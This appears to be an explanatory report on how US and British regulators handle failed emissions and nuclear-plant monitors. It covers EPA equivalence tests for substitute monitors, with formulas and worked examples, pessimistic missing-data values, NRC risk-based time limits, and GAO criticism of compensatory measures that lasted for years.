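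Under Subpart E of the rule, an owner can apply to replace the usual monitor with something else, such as a program that estimates emissions from the plant's operating data. According to eCFR's *Subpart E—Alternative Monitoring Systems*, the owner must show that the substitute matches or beats a certified monitor on four criteria:

- Precision: the substitute's readings pass three statistical tests against those of the certified monitor.
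- Reliability: it can supply valid hourly averages for at least 95 percent of the plant's operating hours over a year. A plant that never stops could miss 438 hours, or about 18 days.
- Accessibility: the owner can produce the reports and on-site records that the rule requires.
- Timeliness: the substitute keeps a continuous, permanent hourly record and can issue each day's data within 24 hours.

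The last two are easy to overlook. A technician who samples the gas by hand might measure it very accurately but wait three days for the laboratory's results. The owner must also run daily checks equivalent to those on a certified monitor, or show that the substitute doesn't need them.

### The three tests of precision

The applicant runs the substitute alongside a certified monitor and pairs their hourly average readings. The rule requires pairs for at least 90 percent of 720 operating hours, or 648 pairs from 30 days of operation. For a gas monitor, the applicant must also collect at least 24 consecutive hours of pairs for every other fuel with a significantly different sulfur content. The applicant may not fill gaps in the test data with estimates.

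If the substitute passes on some fuels but not all, the applicant may collect up to 1,440 more hours of data. It must then repeat the tests on the data from the entire period, so it can't discard a month of poor results.

In the formulas below, v is the certified monitor's reading for an hour and p is the substitute's reading for the same hour. A bar over a letter means the average, n is the number of pairs, and Σ means the sum over all pairs.

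The F-test compares how widely the two sets of readings vary. The variance of each set is the sum of the squared distances from its average, divided by one less than the number of readings. F is the substitute's variance divided by the certified monitor's:

- Sᵥ² = Σ(v − v̄)² ÷ (n − 1)
- Sₚ² = Σ(p − p̄)² ÷ (n − 1)
- F = Sₚ² ÷ Sᵥ²

The substitute fails if F exceeds a critical value from a standard table at 95 percent confidence. The critical value depends on the number of pairs, n. For large samples of equal size, its natural logarithm is close to 1.645 × √(4 ÷ (n − 1)). With 648 pairs, the logarithm is 0.129, so the critical value is about 1.14.

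The correlation test measures how closely the two instruments rise and fall together. The coefficient r is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship:

- r = Σ(p − p̄)(v − v̄) ÷ √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(v − v̄)²]

The substitute fails if r is below 0.8.

The t-test for bias checks whether the substitute reads low on average. The formulas come from Appendix A of Part 75, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. For each pair, the applicant subtracts the substitute's reading from the certified one to get the difference d. It then calculates the average difference, d̄, and the standard deviation of the differences, s. The allowance for chance, called the confidence coefficient, is:

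- cc = t × s ÷ √n

With more than 61 pairs, t is 1.960. The substitute fails if the mean difference, d̄, is greater than the confidence coefficient, cc. A substitute that reads high has a negative d̄ and passes no matter how large its error is, because the rule is meant to prevent plants from under-reporting. The same test would be less suitable for a fire alarm, because it sets no limit on false alarms.

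### A worked example with 648 pairs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certified monitor records an average of 400 parts per million (ppm) of sulfur dioxide over 648 hours, with a standard deviation of 50 ppm and therefore a variance of 50², or 2,500. The owner tests four substitutes alongside it.

The first substitute has an average of 399 ppm, a standard deviation of 51 ppm and a correlation of 0.95 with the certified monitor. Its variance is 2,601, so F is 2,601 ÷ 2,500, or 1.04. The variance of the differences is 2,500 + 2,601 − (2 × 0.95 × 50 × 51), or 256, so their standard deviation, s, is 16 ppm. The allowance for chance is 1.96 × 16 ÷ √648, or 1.2 ppm. The average shortfall of 1 ppm is within that allowance, so this substitute passes all three tests.

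| Substitute | Average (ppm) | Standard deviation (ppm) | F (limit 1.14) | r (minimum 0.8) | Shortfall and allowance (ppm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 399 | 51 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1, allowance 1.2 | Passes |
| Damped | 400 | 28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0, allowance 3.0 | Fails on correlation |
| Reads low | 360 | 46 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 40, allowance 0.8 | Fails on bias |
| Noisy | 400 | 60 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0, allowance 2.6 | Fails on variance |

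Each hour, the damped sensor's reading moves only about a tenth of the way towards the true level. This smooths out the peaks and dips, so the readings have very low variance and the sensor does extremely well on the F-test. The F-test compares the spread of the readings, not the size of their errors, so even a gauge stuck at 400 ppm would pass. The damped sensor fails the correlation test because its readings are still rising after the real concentration has begun to fall.

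A sensor that reads sulfur dioxide 10 percent low still follows every rise and fall, so its correlation with the original monitor is nearly perfect. Correlation isn't affected by an error that is constant or a fixed percentage of the reading. Only the bias test shows that the plant would underreport its emissions.

For certified monitors, Appendix A lets the owner correct this kind of error by multiplying later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

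- factor = 1 + d̄ ÷ average reading of the monitor

Here the factor is 1 + 40 ÷ 360, or 1.111, which raises the average from 360 back to 400. Subpart E requires a substitute to pass the bias test but does not mention this correction. The owner of a certified monitor applies the factor only from the hour after the test, so earlier low readings stay in the record uncorrected.

The noisy sensor is correct on average and passes the correlation test, but it fails the F-test because random errors make its readings too variable. If random noise is the only fault, the F-test is much stricter than the correlation test. With 648 pairs, such a sensor needs a correlation of about 0.94 to keep F below 1.14. A substitute with a correlation near 0.8 can pass the F-test only if it also understates real changes.

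### Adjusting for hours that resemble each other

The standard formulas treat each hour as a fresh piece of evidence, but a plant emitting a lot at ten o'clock is probably still emitting a lot at eleven. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. The applicant may check for it by correlating each reading, x′, with the one from the hour before, x″:

- ρ = covariance of x′ and x″ ÷ (standard deviation of x′ × standard deviation of x″)

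The applicant converts ρ to a test statistic, Z. If Z is greater than 1.96, the applicant may multiply the variance of that set of readings by a variance inflation factor, which depends on the autocorrelation:

- adjusted S² = factor × S²

The adjustment can be large. In a textbook case where the correlation between hours fades at a steady rate, the variance of a long-run average grows by a factor of (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.8 for the differences between the two instruments, the factor is 9. The 648 hours then give as much information about the average difference as 72 independent hours, and the allowance in the bias test triples. The first substitute could read 3.7 ppm low and still pass, compared with 1.2 ppm without the adjustment.

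The applicant chooses whether to make this adjustment, and can make it separately for the certified monitor, the substitute and the differences. The adjustment can favour a noisy substitute, because random noise weakens the correlation between one hour's reading and the next. The noisy instrument may therefore get a smaller inflation factor than the certified monitor, which makes the adjusted F lower than the original. The rule requires the applicant to submit both the original and adjusted figures, and if a substitute passes only after adjustment, a reviewer should ask why.

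The applicant may also take logarithms of the readings if the readings have a long tail of high values. The logarithms for both instruments must then look normally distributed, based on one statistical test and two kinds of graph.

### Faults that can pass all three tests

With a correlation of 0.8, a straight-line relationship with the substitute leaves 36 percent of the variance in the certified readings unexplained. In the example, someone who knew only the long-run average of 400 ppm would typically be wrong by about 50 ppm in any given hour. Adding the substitute's reading, corrected in the best possible way, would reduce that typical error only to 30 ppm.

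The coefficient also depends on how much the plant's emissions change during the test. A sensor with random errors of 30 ppm has a correlation of 0.86 when the standard deviation of the real concentration is 50 ppm, but only 0.55 when it is 20 ppm. The sensor is equally accurate in both cases. An applicant could therefore raise a mediocre substitute's correlation by testing it during a month when emissions changed a lot. For fine particles in outdoor air, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) limits the correlation and also the slope and intercept of the line relating the two instruments' readings.

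Rare peaks have little effect on any of the three tests. Suppose a substitute performs like the first one in the table, but without its 1 ppm average error, for 645 of the 648 hours. In the other three hours, the concentration jumps to 900 ppm but the substitute reads only 500 ppm. F is 0.72, the correlation is 0.85, and the average shortfall of 1.9 ppm is within the allowance of 2.4 ppm. The substitute passes all three tests even though it reads 400 ppm too low in each peak hour.

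This failure has little effect on counting allowances, because the plant under-reports its total by less than half a percent if the flow of gas is steady. But a leak alarm might be needed only in those three hours. An organisation that borrows the EPA's tests for an alarm would need another test for peaks, such as the share of known events that the substitute detects. The EPA also requires applicants to submit graphs of both instruments' readings and the percentage difference for every hour, which could show a reviewer the missed peaks.

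Hourly averages can hide delays too. If a sensor takes ten minutes to respond, its hourly average may barely change, but ten minutes could be too long for an operator who has to close a valve.

Another problem with the F-test and the bias test is that a substitute passes if the data do not show it to be worse. On a second fuel, the applicant may have only 24 pairs, which raises the critical value of F to about 2.0, so a substitute whose standard deviation is 40 percent larger than the certified monitor's can pass. The software maker Analyse-it warns in its manual that a small sample can miss a meaningful bias, while a large one can detect a bias too small to matter. In the worked example, the first substitute would fail with a shortfall of 2 ppm, which is only half a percent of the average.

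The standards body ASTM (2021) defines equivalence differently, as a difference no larger than limits chosen beforehand. An applicant using this definition would first decide how much error is acceptable and then show that the likely error falls within it. The EPA does something similar when it audits certified monitors. Appendix A calculates their relative accuracy as:

- relative accuracy = (|d̄| + cc) ÷ average reference reading × 100

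The audit's usual limit is 10 percent. The owner adds the allowance for chance to the measured error, so noise and a small sample make the audit harder to pass, whereas they make the bias test easier to pass. An organisation designing its own equivalence test would do better to copy the audit formula.

### The need for a working reference

Subpart E requires the owner to compare the substitute's readings with simultaneous readings from a fully certified monitor or an EPA reference method, a standard test procedure that the agency accepts as accurate. If the certified monitor has failed and no reference method is running, the owner can't collect the 648 pairs of readings. The owner may have years of old readings from the monitor, but they come from different hours and can't show whether the substitute is accurate now.

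Comparing the substitute with a degraded monitor could be misleading. If the old monitor has become noisy, its higher variance lowers F, and a noisy substitute is more likely to pass. If the old monitor has started to read low, a substitute that reads equally low will seem unbiased. The two may also agree because they share a fault, such as a leak in a common sampling pipe.

Even with a reference available, the test also takes 30 days of operation, and technicians may have repaired the original by then. Subpart E therefore works best for approving a permanent alternative or preparing for a future failure. In an emergency, the owner needs evidence it already has or can collect within hours.

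Testing the substitute in advance gives the strongest evidence. eCFR's *Subpart D—Missing Data Substitution Procedures* allows an owner to use a backup monitor's readings in place of the main monitor's only if the backup was certified before the outage. Some backups run and undergo checks all the time, but staff must test the accuracy of those kept idle before each period of use.

The EPA has also accepted predictive systems, which estimate emissions from plant operating data. The agency tested such systems for nitrogen oxides at gas-fired turbines and boilers in 2003 and 2004. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* reports that they can be effective for certain gas-fired plants, and possibly oil-fired ones, with proper quality checks. Owners must still petition for approval. A model trained on data from an undamaged burner may be wrong about a damaged one, so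 good results in normal operation don't establish how accurate it will be during a fault.

Subpart E also lets one plant represent a class of similar plants. A company with several identical boilers could test a substitute on one of them while its certified monitor still works, and use the result for the others. The owner has to explain how the tested boiler represents the class. It might not represent a boiler that burns a different coal, because the gas from that coal could interfere with the substitute's sensor.

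If the owner has no tested substitute, it can bring in a testing crew to take measurements with a reference method. When the aim is only to check accuracy, this is much faster than Subpart E's full procedure. An audit of a certified gas monitor needs at least nine paired runs of 21 minutes or more, so the sampling could take little more than three hours. But nine pairs may not be enough to reveal a bias. If the differences had a standard deviation of 16 ppm, as in the first example, the monitor could read an average of 12 ppm below the reference method and still pass the bias test.

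Testers may also run extra pairs and leave up to three out of the calculation, but at least nine must remain, and the testers must report all the data. A reviewer should look at the excluded pairs, since they may come from the conditions in which the monitor works worst. The owner can use a reference method to supply data throughout an outage, but EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) notes that this can be expensive and time-consuming.

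The remaining option is to give the substitute a signal whose true value staff already know. For a gas analyser, they inject gas from a cylinder with a certified concentration and compare it with the reading. If R is the known value, A is the reading and S is the span (the range used to calibrate the instrument), the error is:

- calibration error = |R − A| ÷ S × 100

In daily use, the EPA normally allows a sulfur dioxide monitor an error of up to 5 percent of its span. Staff can also measure how quickly the monitor responds by injecting gas and timing how long the reading takes to complete 95 percent of its change. In Appendix A's example, staff inject the gas at minute 5 and the reading reaches the 95 percent mark at minute 11, a response time of six minutes. This test would catch a damped sensor even if its final reading was correct.

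Staff must inject the signal far enough upstream to test the whole system, or they may repeat Waterford's mistake of testing only part of the function. For an optical analyser that shines light across a chimney, they can put the test gas in a small cell in the light's path. The cell must challenge the entire measuring system, and the gas inside must be more concentrated because the light passes through less of it:

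- concentration in the cell = concentration to imitate × measurement path ÷ cell path

A 10-centimetre cell would need to contain gas at 5,000 ppm to imitate 100 ppm across a five-metre path. Even then, the test would not show whether the light crosses a representative part of the gas stream.

Staff can test the substitute with injected signals even when the original isn't working, but this shows only how the substitute responds to the conditions they choose to imitate. A reference method measures the real gas, with its moisture, dust and changing temperature. An owner that can afford both should use injected gas for speed and range, and the reference method for accuracy under plant conditions.

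### Filling gaps with pessimistic values

If the owner has no valid substitute, Part 75 requires it to report an estimate for every missing hour. Leaving those hours blank would reward the plant for a broken monitor, because it could emit sulfur dioxide without using allowances. Subpart D therefore sets estimates that are generally too high, especially for long outages and unreliable monitors.

Before estimating missing readings, the owner should check whether they were recorded elsewhere. If the computer that processes the data fails while the analyser keeps working, EPA accepts readings from an electronic data logger and lets the owner do the calculations later. It does not accept a paper chart, because someone would have to interpret the line.

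The value used for a real gap depends on the length of the outage and on monitor data availability. Availability is the percentage of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours for which it has valid data from the main monitor, a certified backup, a reference method or an approved alternative. Simpler rules apply to new monitors at first.

The table gives the current standard tiers for sulfur dioxide, from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last column continues the invented example, with readings of 400 ppm just before and after the outage, a recent maximum of 560 ppm and a maximum potential concentration of 2,000 ppm. A tenth of readings are above the 90th percentile.

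| Availability | Length of outage | Value for each missing hour | Example (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 400 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | The greater of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 464 |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 400 |
| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | The greater of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 482 |
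| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 560 |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration | 2,000 |

The rules for nitrogen oxides and gas flow have the same tiers but generally use data from the previous 2,160 valid hours at a similar plant output.

Suppose the plant emits one ton an hour at 400 ppm. If the monitor's availability is above 95 percent and technicians repair it in 24 hours, the plant reports 24 tons. If they take 25 hours, the higher value applies to the whole outage and the plant reports 29 tons. The extra hour means the plant needs five more allowances instead of one. If availability were below 80 percent, the plant would need 125 allowances for the same 25 hours.

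The owner recalculates availability every hour, so a plant can move through the tiers during a long outage. A plant that runs continuously and starts with a perfect record would drop below 95 percent availability after about 18 days without valid data, below 90 percent after 36 days and below 80 percent after 73 days.

The owner still has an incentive to keep the monitor working after a repair, because the missing hours stay in the calculation until the plant has run another 8,760 hours. If the monitor keeps breaking down, the missing hours add up and each new outage costs more. This limits the repeated use of short grace periods, unlike the three-day rule for flight recorders. Backup readings count towards availability, so the owner also has a reason to buy and certify a backup. The strength of these incentives depends on the price of allowances.

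The lowest tier could still understate emissions. An owner that expected trouble with its scrubber, the equipment that removes sulfur dioxide, could switch off the monitor and report the average of two clean hours. To prevent this, EPA requires plants with add-on pollution controls to have operating data showing that the controls worked during the gap. A plant without this data must report the maximum potential value for each hour. If the data shows the controls worked, a plant with low monitor availability may report a lower value based on its controlled emissions.

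An outage's tier also depends on when it occurs, because EPA's 2009 guide treats an outage that continues past the end of a calendar quarter as two outages. A 48-hour outage centered on midnight at the end of 31 March would count as two 24-hour outages, so a plant with high availability would avoid the higher value.

The same penalties can apply to a monitor that works perfectly, because if staff miss the deadline for a required quality test, the later readings become invalid and the owner must replace them. During the COVID-19 emergency, travel and access restrictions made some tests difficult or impossible, so EPA temporarily extended their deadlines to avoid exposing operators and other essential workers to infection. A regulator that uses pessimistic substitute values should decide in advance how to treat tests that nobody can safely carry out.

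Pessimistic filling works well for emissions because an engineer can estimate the highest concentration a plant could produce, and the plant pays for any overestimate through allowances. It is much harder to apply to a flight recorder, since no "maximum" recording could help investigators explain a crash. A value that staff calculate after an outage also can't warn anyone during it. For a leak monitor, the closest equivalent would be to assume the worst possible leak, which would require operators to shut the reactor down. Treating an AI model as dangerous until reliable tests show otherwise follows the same reasoning and can be just as costly.

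## Calculating the added risk and setting a time limit

A substitute that fails a test of equivalence may still be acceptable for a few days, because running a plant at a higher risk for a week adds much less danger than doing so for a year. US nuclear licensees can calculate how many days are acceptable using a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident.

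The basic calculation is:

- added risk = rise in the risk rate × time

In the 2011 edition of its Regulatory Guide 1.177, NRC applies this to requests for a longer completion time. The guide's main measure is the incremental conditional core damage probability, the added chance of serious damage to the reactor's fuel during one outage of the equipment:

- added core damage probability = (core damage frequency with the equipment out of service − normal core damage frequency) × length of the outage

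The incremental conditional large early release probability uses the same formula for a worse outcome, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get to safety. The limits depend on the request:

| Request | Added core damage probability must be below | Added large release probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent change to a completion time | 1 in a million per outage | 1 in 10 million per outage |
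| One-time change | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| One-time change with effective substitutes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

A permanent change must also meet separate limits on the plant's average yearly risk, because the technical specifications don't usually restrict how often an outage may happen.

NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) announced a new edition of the guide, and a licensee making a request now should check the limits in that edition. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September, still uses one in a million as a core damage threshold.

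These limits are conventions that the NRC chose to match the industry's existing maintenance guidelines, which separate work that needs only normal controls from work that needs extra precautions. The agency calls the figures approximate and does not approve a change based on them alone. The licensee must also show that the plant keeps its defence in depth and enough safety margin.

### From a risk to a number of days

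Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 in 100,000 per year and rises to 5 in 100,000 when a monitor is out of service. The rise is 3 in 100,000 per year, so:

- 30 days add 3 ÷ 100,000 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 2.5 in a million
- 12 days add 3 ÷ 100,000 × 12 ÷ 365, or about 1 in a million

To find the longest permitted outage, the licensee divides the limit on added risk by the rise in risk, which here gives 12.2 days. A 30-day outage is too long for a permanent change, but the licensee could request it as a one-time change if it had effective substitutes. Under the looser limit, the outage could last up to 122 days.

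Under the ordinary limit, one outage can add a core damage risk of one in a million, about as much as this plant would accumulate in 18 days of running with everything working.

The limit on large releases can be stricter. If the same fault raised the frequency of a large early release from 2 to 6 in a million per year, the added probability would reach the limit of one in 10 million after nine days. The licensee has to meet both limits, so it would have nine days instead of 12.

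### How much time a substitute adds

A good substitute reduces the rise in risk and so lengthens the permitted time. Suppose the substitute fully replaces the monitor whenever it works, and its failures have nothing to do with the plant's other faults. The remaining rise is then roughly the original rise multiplied by the substitute's chance of failing:

| Chance that the substitute fails when needed | Remaining rise per year | Days to reach 1 in a million |
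|---|---|---|
| 100% (no substitute) | 3 in 100,000 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 24 |
| 20% | 6 in a million | 61 |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 122 |
| 1% | 3 in 10 million | 1,217 |

The time limit depends almost entirely on how often the patrol misses a fire, and the licensee may have little evidence for that number. If engineers assume that a patrol misses one fire in ten, they can justify 122 days. If it really misses half, those 122 days add a risk of five in a million, which is five times the limit. To justify a 30-day repair, they only need to show that the substitute works about 60 percent of the time. Starting from the repair time is often better, because a reviewer can more easily judge whether a patrol works at least 60 percent of the time than whether it works exactly 90 percent of the time.

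A substitute may also cover only some of the accidents the monitor would have caught. If a camera can see 80 percent of the places where a fire could start, a fifth of the added risk remains even if the camera never fails, and the limit can't exceed 61 days. If the camera also misses one in ten of the fires it could see, the limit falls to 43 days.

A fire patrol can lose most of its benefit if it is likely to arrive too late. In NRC's example of the cracked cable wrapping, an hourly patrol had an 8 to 13 percent chance of arriving before the fire damaged the cable. Even if every patrol that arrived in time put the fire out, patrolling would extend a 12-day limit by only one or two days.

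The licensee also has to count the time before the substitute is in place. *Optimization of Fire Protection Impairments at Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), from EPRI, an industry research institute, separates the time needed to start a substitute from the time needed to correct the fault. In the example, each day without a substitute uses as much of the allowance as ten days with one that fails 10 percent of the time. If staff take three days to set up the substitute, the total permitted time falls from 122 days to about 95, while a delay of an hour makes almost no difference.

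When a licensee relies on substitute measures, NRC asks it to present the risk with and without them and to explain how it credited each one. The licensee may count only measures it is not already taking credit for, so it cannot offer operators' existing rounds as a substitute, as industry representatives did in 2010. If NRC approves the change, the new measures become part of the plant's licensing basis.

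The agency also warns against relying too heavily on procedures and patrols under optimistic assumptions about their reliability. Its examples of useful measures include testing the remaining train before starting maintenance on the other, not working on both at once, and improving operators' training. Unlike a patrol, testing the remaining train gives the licensee direct evidence before the outage that the equipment it is relying on works.

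A reviewer should also check that the licensee has not counted the same substitute twice. The looser limit for a one-time change is already an allowance for plants with effective substitutes. If the licensee uses that limit and also reduces the calculated risk by 90 percent because of the substitute, the permitted time in the example becomes more than three years, which would be hard to describe as temporary.

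### What the calculation leaves out

Risk models mainly cover equipment that prevents an accident or limits its harm, so they omit many monitors. The NRC lets a licensee build a separate model for a missing system, or assume that any failure within the system disables all of it. The second method overstates the risk, which is safe but shortens the permitted time. Both methods work only if the system shares no components with other systems, its failure does not damage other equipment, and its failure has little or no effect on how often accidents start.

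A leak monitor can easily violate the last of these conditions, because the pipe break it is meant to prevent would itself start an accident. A licensee therefore can't just add the monitor to the existing model as a separate component. It has to estimate how many more cracks would go unnoticed and how many of those would become breaks, and the second number may be very uncertain.

The formula works even less well for monitors whose purpose is to record evidence. A recorder that stores plant data for investigators does not help cool the reactor, so its failure adds no core damage risk and the formula gives an infinite time limit. The formula does not measure the knowledge about accidents that is lost when the recorder fails. Regulators have to set a limit for such monitors on other grounds, as they did for flight recorders.

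The reliability of human patrols is hard to quantify because NRC gives no measured rate at which they miss fires. In 2006, EPRI set out to develop a method for deciding how long a plant could operate with an impaired condition while a substitute was in place. The method had to be simple enough to give plant staff a first answer within 30 minutes to a few hours. EPRI's first report listed the faults, the substitutes and the questions to ask, but left the method for answering them to later phases. Specialists from the plants and their insurer had identified these substitutes as a high-priority way to save money. Saving money is a legitimate aim, but it is also a reason to examine optimistic failure rates carefully.

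The NRC argues that errors in the risk model usually have little effect on requests for more time. The model may be wrong about how often pumps fail, but the same error affects the calculations with and without the monitor. This argument is reasonable for equipment already in the model, but it does not apply to the substitute, whose failure rate is used only in the calculation without the monitor.

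Several faults at once can add far more risk than the same faults one at a time, and longer completion times make such overlaps more likely. NRC notes that these overlaps have little effect on a plant's average risk but can greatly increase the risk while they last. Besides the calculation, the agency therefore requires the licensee to identify dangerous combinations in advance, restrict them, and have a programme for assessing the plant's actual condition as work proceeds. If a smoke detector is out of service, for example, the plant might forbid maintenance on the sprinklers in the same room.

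The permitted outage also depends on why the monitor is out of service. Suppose the monitor has an identical backup, and the added risk comes entirely from the chance that the backup fails too, which is 1 percent in the risk model. That estimate may be reasonable if technicians have removed the monitor for routine cleaning. But if the monitor broke because of a manufacturing fault, the backup may have the same fault. If engineers raise the backup's chance of failure to 10 percent, the added risk becomes about ten times as large, and the permitted outage shrinks from 12 days to just over one.

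Some licensees have NRC approval to calculate a completion time themselves when a fault occurs. NRC inspectors check for the possibility that the remaining equipment has the same fault. If a licensee can't rule this out with high confidence before the ordinary completion time ends, NRC requires it to either raise the probability of a shared fault in the calculation or add precautions that the calculation does not already include. Inspectors may also walk through the plant to confirm that the equipment counted as working is available.

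The model can become outdated, as Oconee's alarm calculation did when the coolant became cleaner. NRC checked licensees' models when it approved these programmes, but it found that its routine oversight included no follow-up inspection to confirm that the models still matched the plants. After visiting eight sites, the agency wrote guidance for such checks. The calculation also does not change the monitor's legal status. NRC explains in its operability guidance that equipment can count as available in the risk model and still be inoperable under the licence.

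The formula also usually leaves out the risk of shutting down. If shutting down and restarting the plant in the example carried a core damage risk of two in a million, running without the monitor for up to 24 days would be safer. The NRC accepts such comparisons, particularly when the equipment is needed for the shutdown. But it does not want a licensee to justify one large risk by pointing to another. If every option is too dangerous, the licensee should look for ways to reduce the risk before asking for more time.

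Finally, the time limit covers only future exposure. If the monitor in the example had been failing unnoticed for three years, the plant would already have accumulated an added risk of 90 in a million. A 12-day limit starting on the day of discovery makes sense as a deadline for repair, but the one in a million it allows would be in addition to that earlier risk.

### The dispute over "time at risk"

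Taken literally, the formula would allow almost any increase in risk if it were brief enough. A fault that raised the core damage frequency by 1 in 1,000 per year would leave the example plant with about 50 times its normal risk, yet the plant could run in that state for almost nine hours before reaching the ordinary limit.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, is wary of this reasoning, which it calls a "time at risk" argument. In its Safety Assessment Principles, it expects sufficient control of radiological hazards at all times and does not treat a short duration as enough by itself to justify a period of higher risk. British law also requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, so a licensee must take a precaution unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

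The difference is clearest when an inexpensive precaution is available. Suppose the plant in the example expects to repair its monitor in ten days. It would be within the US numerical limit without any substitute. A British licensee that could borrow a portable monitor for those ten days would normally have to do so, even though the total added risk is low, because the benefit is real and the cost is small.

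The case for counting time is that ignoring duration could force a plant to shut down for a ten-minute test. The British position also takes duration into account, since the length of the exposure affects how much benefit a precaution brings. The two countries' approaches are closer than the formula suggests, because the NRC requires defence in depth as well as a small calculated increase in risk. The British approach is the better safeguard where risk estimates are weak, since a licensee can often tell that a portable monitor would help without knowing the core damage frequency.

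In the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, the international standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems, in which a sensor detects a dangerous condition and equipment brings the process to a safe state. Technicians sometimes bypass a sensor, disconnecting it from the automatic shutdown to test or repair it while the process runs. The standard allows this only if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk adequately. The company must plan and document these measures and set operating limits for the bypass, such as its duration.

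When a storage tank's high-level sensor is out of service, the measures might include filling the tank more slowly and having an operator watch a separate gauge who can close the inlet valve. Even a short bypass matters when the system has to be very reliable. If a safety system may fail no more than once in 100 demands, three days a year of unprotected operation account for 0.8 of that 1 percent. That leaves only 0.2 percent for ordinary equipment failures, so the company needs the operator at the gauge even for those three days.

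### Temporary measures that lasted for years

NRC expects licensees to make repairs at the first available opportunity but sets no firm deadline. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), NRC considers a compensatory measure extended once it has been in place for more than 18 months. A licensee that passes 18 months does not have to stop operating.

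Eighteen months is a very long time under the risk formula. To keep the added risk below one in a million over that period, a fault with its substitute in place could raise the core damage frequency by no more than about 0.7 in a million per year. The monitor in the example would need a substitute that failed only about 2 percent of the time. Some faults are small enough to meet this limit easily, but the licensee should have to show that a given fault does.

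GAO auditors found a much longer case during their 2008 review, at a plant that had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in structural barriers. The exposure grew each year, so an argument that was sound for the first month did not automatically hold in the fifth year.

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) recommended that the NRC:

- define how long an interim measure may last and identify those that had exceeded the limit;
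- assess the safety significance of the long-running measures;
- set a time after which a licensee with a significant one must make the repair or request an exemption;
- develop a plan and deadlines for resolving them.

NRC did not adopt these limits, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. NRC conceded that long-term use was less than ideal but said it raised no safety concerns. Plants had defence in depth, and inspectors periodically checked a sample of the measures at each plant.

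In an April 2009 letter to Senator Thomas Carper, the NRC concluded that adequate compensatory measures provide comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". This fits poorly with the agency's description of such measures as temporary. The conclusion also depends largely on the measures being adequate, and an inspector who sees only a sample of them can't confirm that they all are.

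The safety record gives the agency some support. NRC officials and industry representatives told GAO that no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. Operators at 54 plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007. This suggests that the layers of protection usually work together. But it is weak evidence about long-running substitutes in particular, because these totals don't show how many of the fires started in places that depended on one.

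GAO had also recommended a central database of exemptions, compensatory measures and manual actions by operators. In December 2009 NRC completed a database of exemptions, and GAO accepted this as implementing the recommendation. For the other items, NRC relied on licensees' own records and its inspection samples. Because the database lists departures that NRC has formally approved, it would not include a patrol that had continued for five years without an exemption, which was the problem GAO had found.

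In July 2008 the NRC's commissioners asked for a plan to measure whether fire regulation was improving. They suggested that the baseline could be the number and type of all faults covered by compensatory measures in 2007, with the measures used for each. The staff then planned to track the closure of long-term measures as part of a wider programme to settle the technical disputes behind them. In May 2011, NRC staff said the monitoring was continuing and was documented in public memoranda, the latest from that April.

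When GAO revisited the subject in 2012, it credited NRC with progress on the underlying problems but confirmed that the agency had not implemented the recommendation on extended measures. NRC was using new metrics to track its staff's progress in resolving the causes. Plants moving to fire rules based on risk assessment were correcting some of the faults through modifications. Removing the causes is better than managing the substitute measures well, but it does not set a time limit on the measures used when the next fault occurs.

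Few later figures exist, and some come from critics. In 2017 Lochbaum counted a dozen reactors relying on substitutes, which suggests that the practice had not ended, but his count does not include how long each outage lasted. The NRC denied the 2017 petition, leaving licensees without a binding time limit. Without a public count of open measures and how long each has been open, nobody outside the agency can easily tell whether long-term reliance has become rare.

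### Keeping a temporary measure temporary

A temporary measure needs an expiry date from the first day. It should expire when the repair can reasonably be finished or when the added risk reaches its limit, whichever is earlier. If technicians need five days for a repair and the added risk would reach its limit after 12, the measure should expire after five. The remaining seven days are a margin for unexpected problems, and the licensee should have to explain any use of them. An instruction to repair "at the first available opportunity" is weaker because the licensee can keep postponing the repair by saying that no opportunity was available.

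The licensee should also make one person responsible for the repair, with the authority to order parts, assign technicians and stop operation. This should not be the person on patrol, who can maintain the substitute measure but can't repair the monitor. A third person should approve extensions, since the person responsible for the repair will be judged partly on whether the plant keeps running.

Each extension needs a new justification that covers the whole period since the fault was found. Otherwise the licensee can divide a long outage into short ones that each appear to add little risk. In the example, each of four consecutive 12-day periods adds about one in a million to the risk, but the full 48 days add four in a million. Where licensees calculate their own completion times, NRC inspectors check a running 52-week total of the risk from all outages that went past the ordinary limit.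 This check also catches a monitor that breaks down repeatedly after short repairs.

The new justification should use what the licensee has learned since the last one. Missed patrols, false alarms and slow responses are evidence of the substitute's actual failure rate. If a patrol that engineers expected to work 90 percent of the time has failed two of its first five unannounced tests, they should recalculate the time limit. Five tests are too few to establish a new rate, but two failures cast doubt on the old one. The licensee should also explain why the repair is late and what has changed to make the new date believable.

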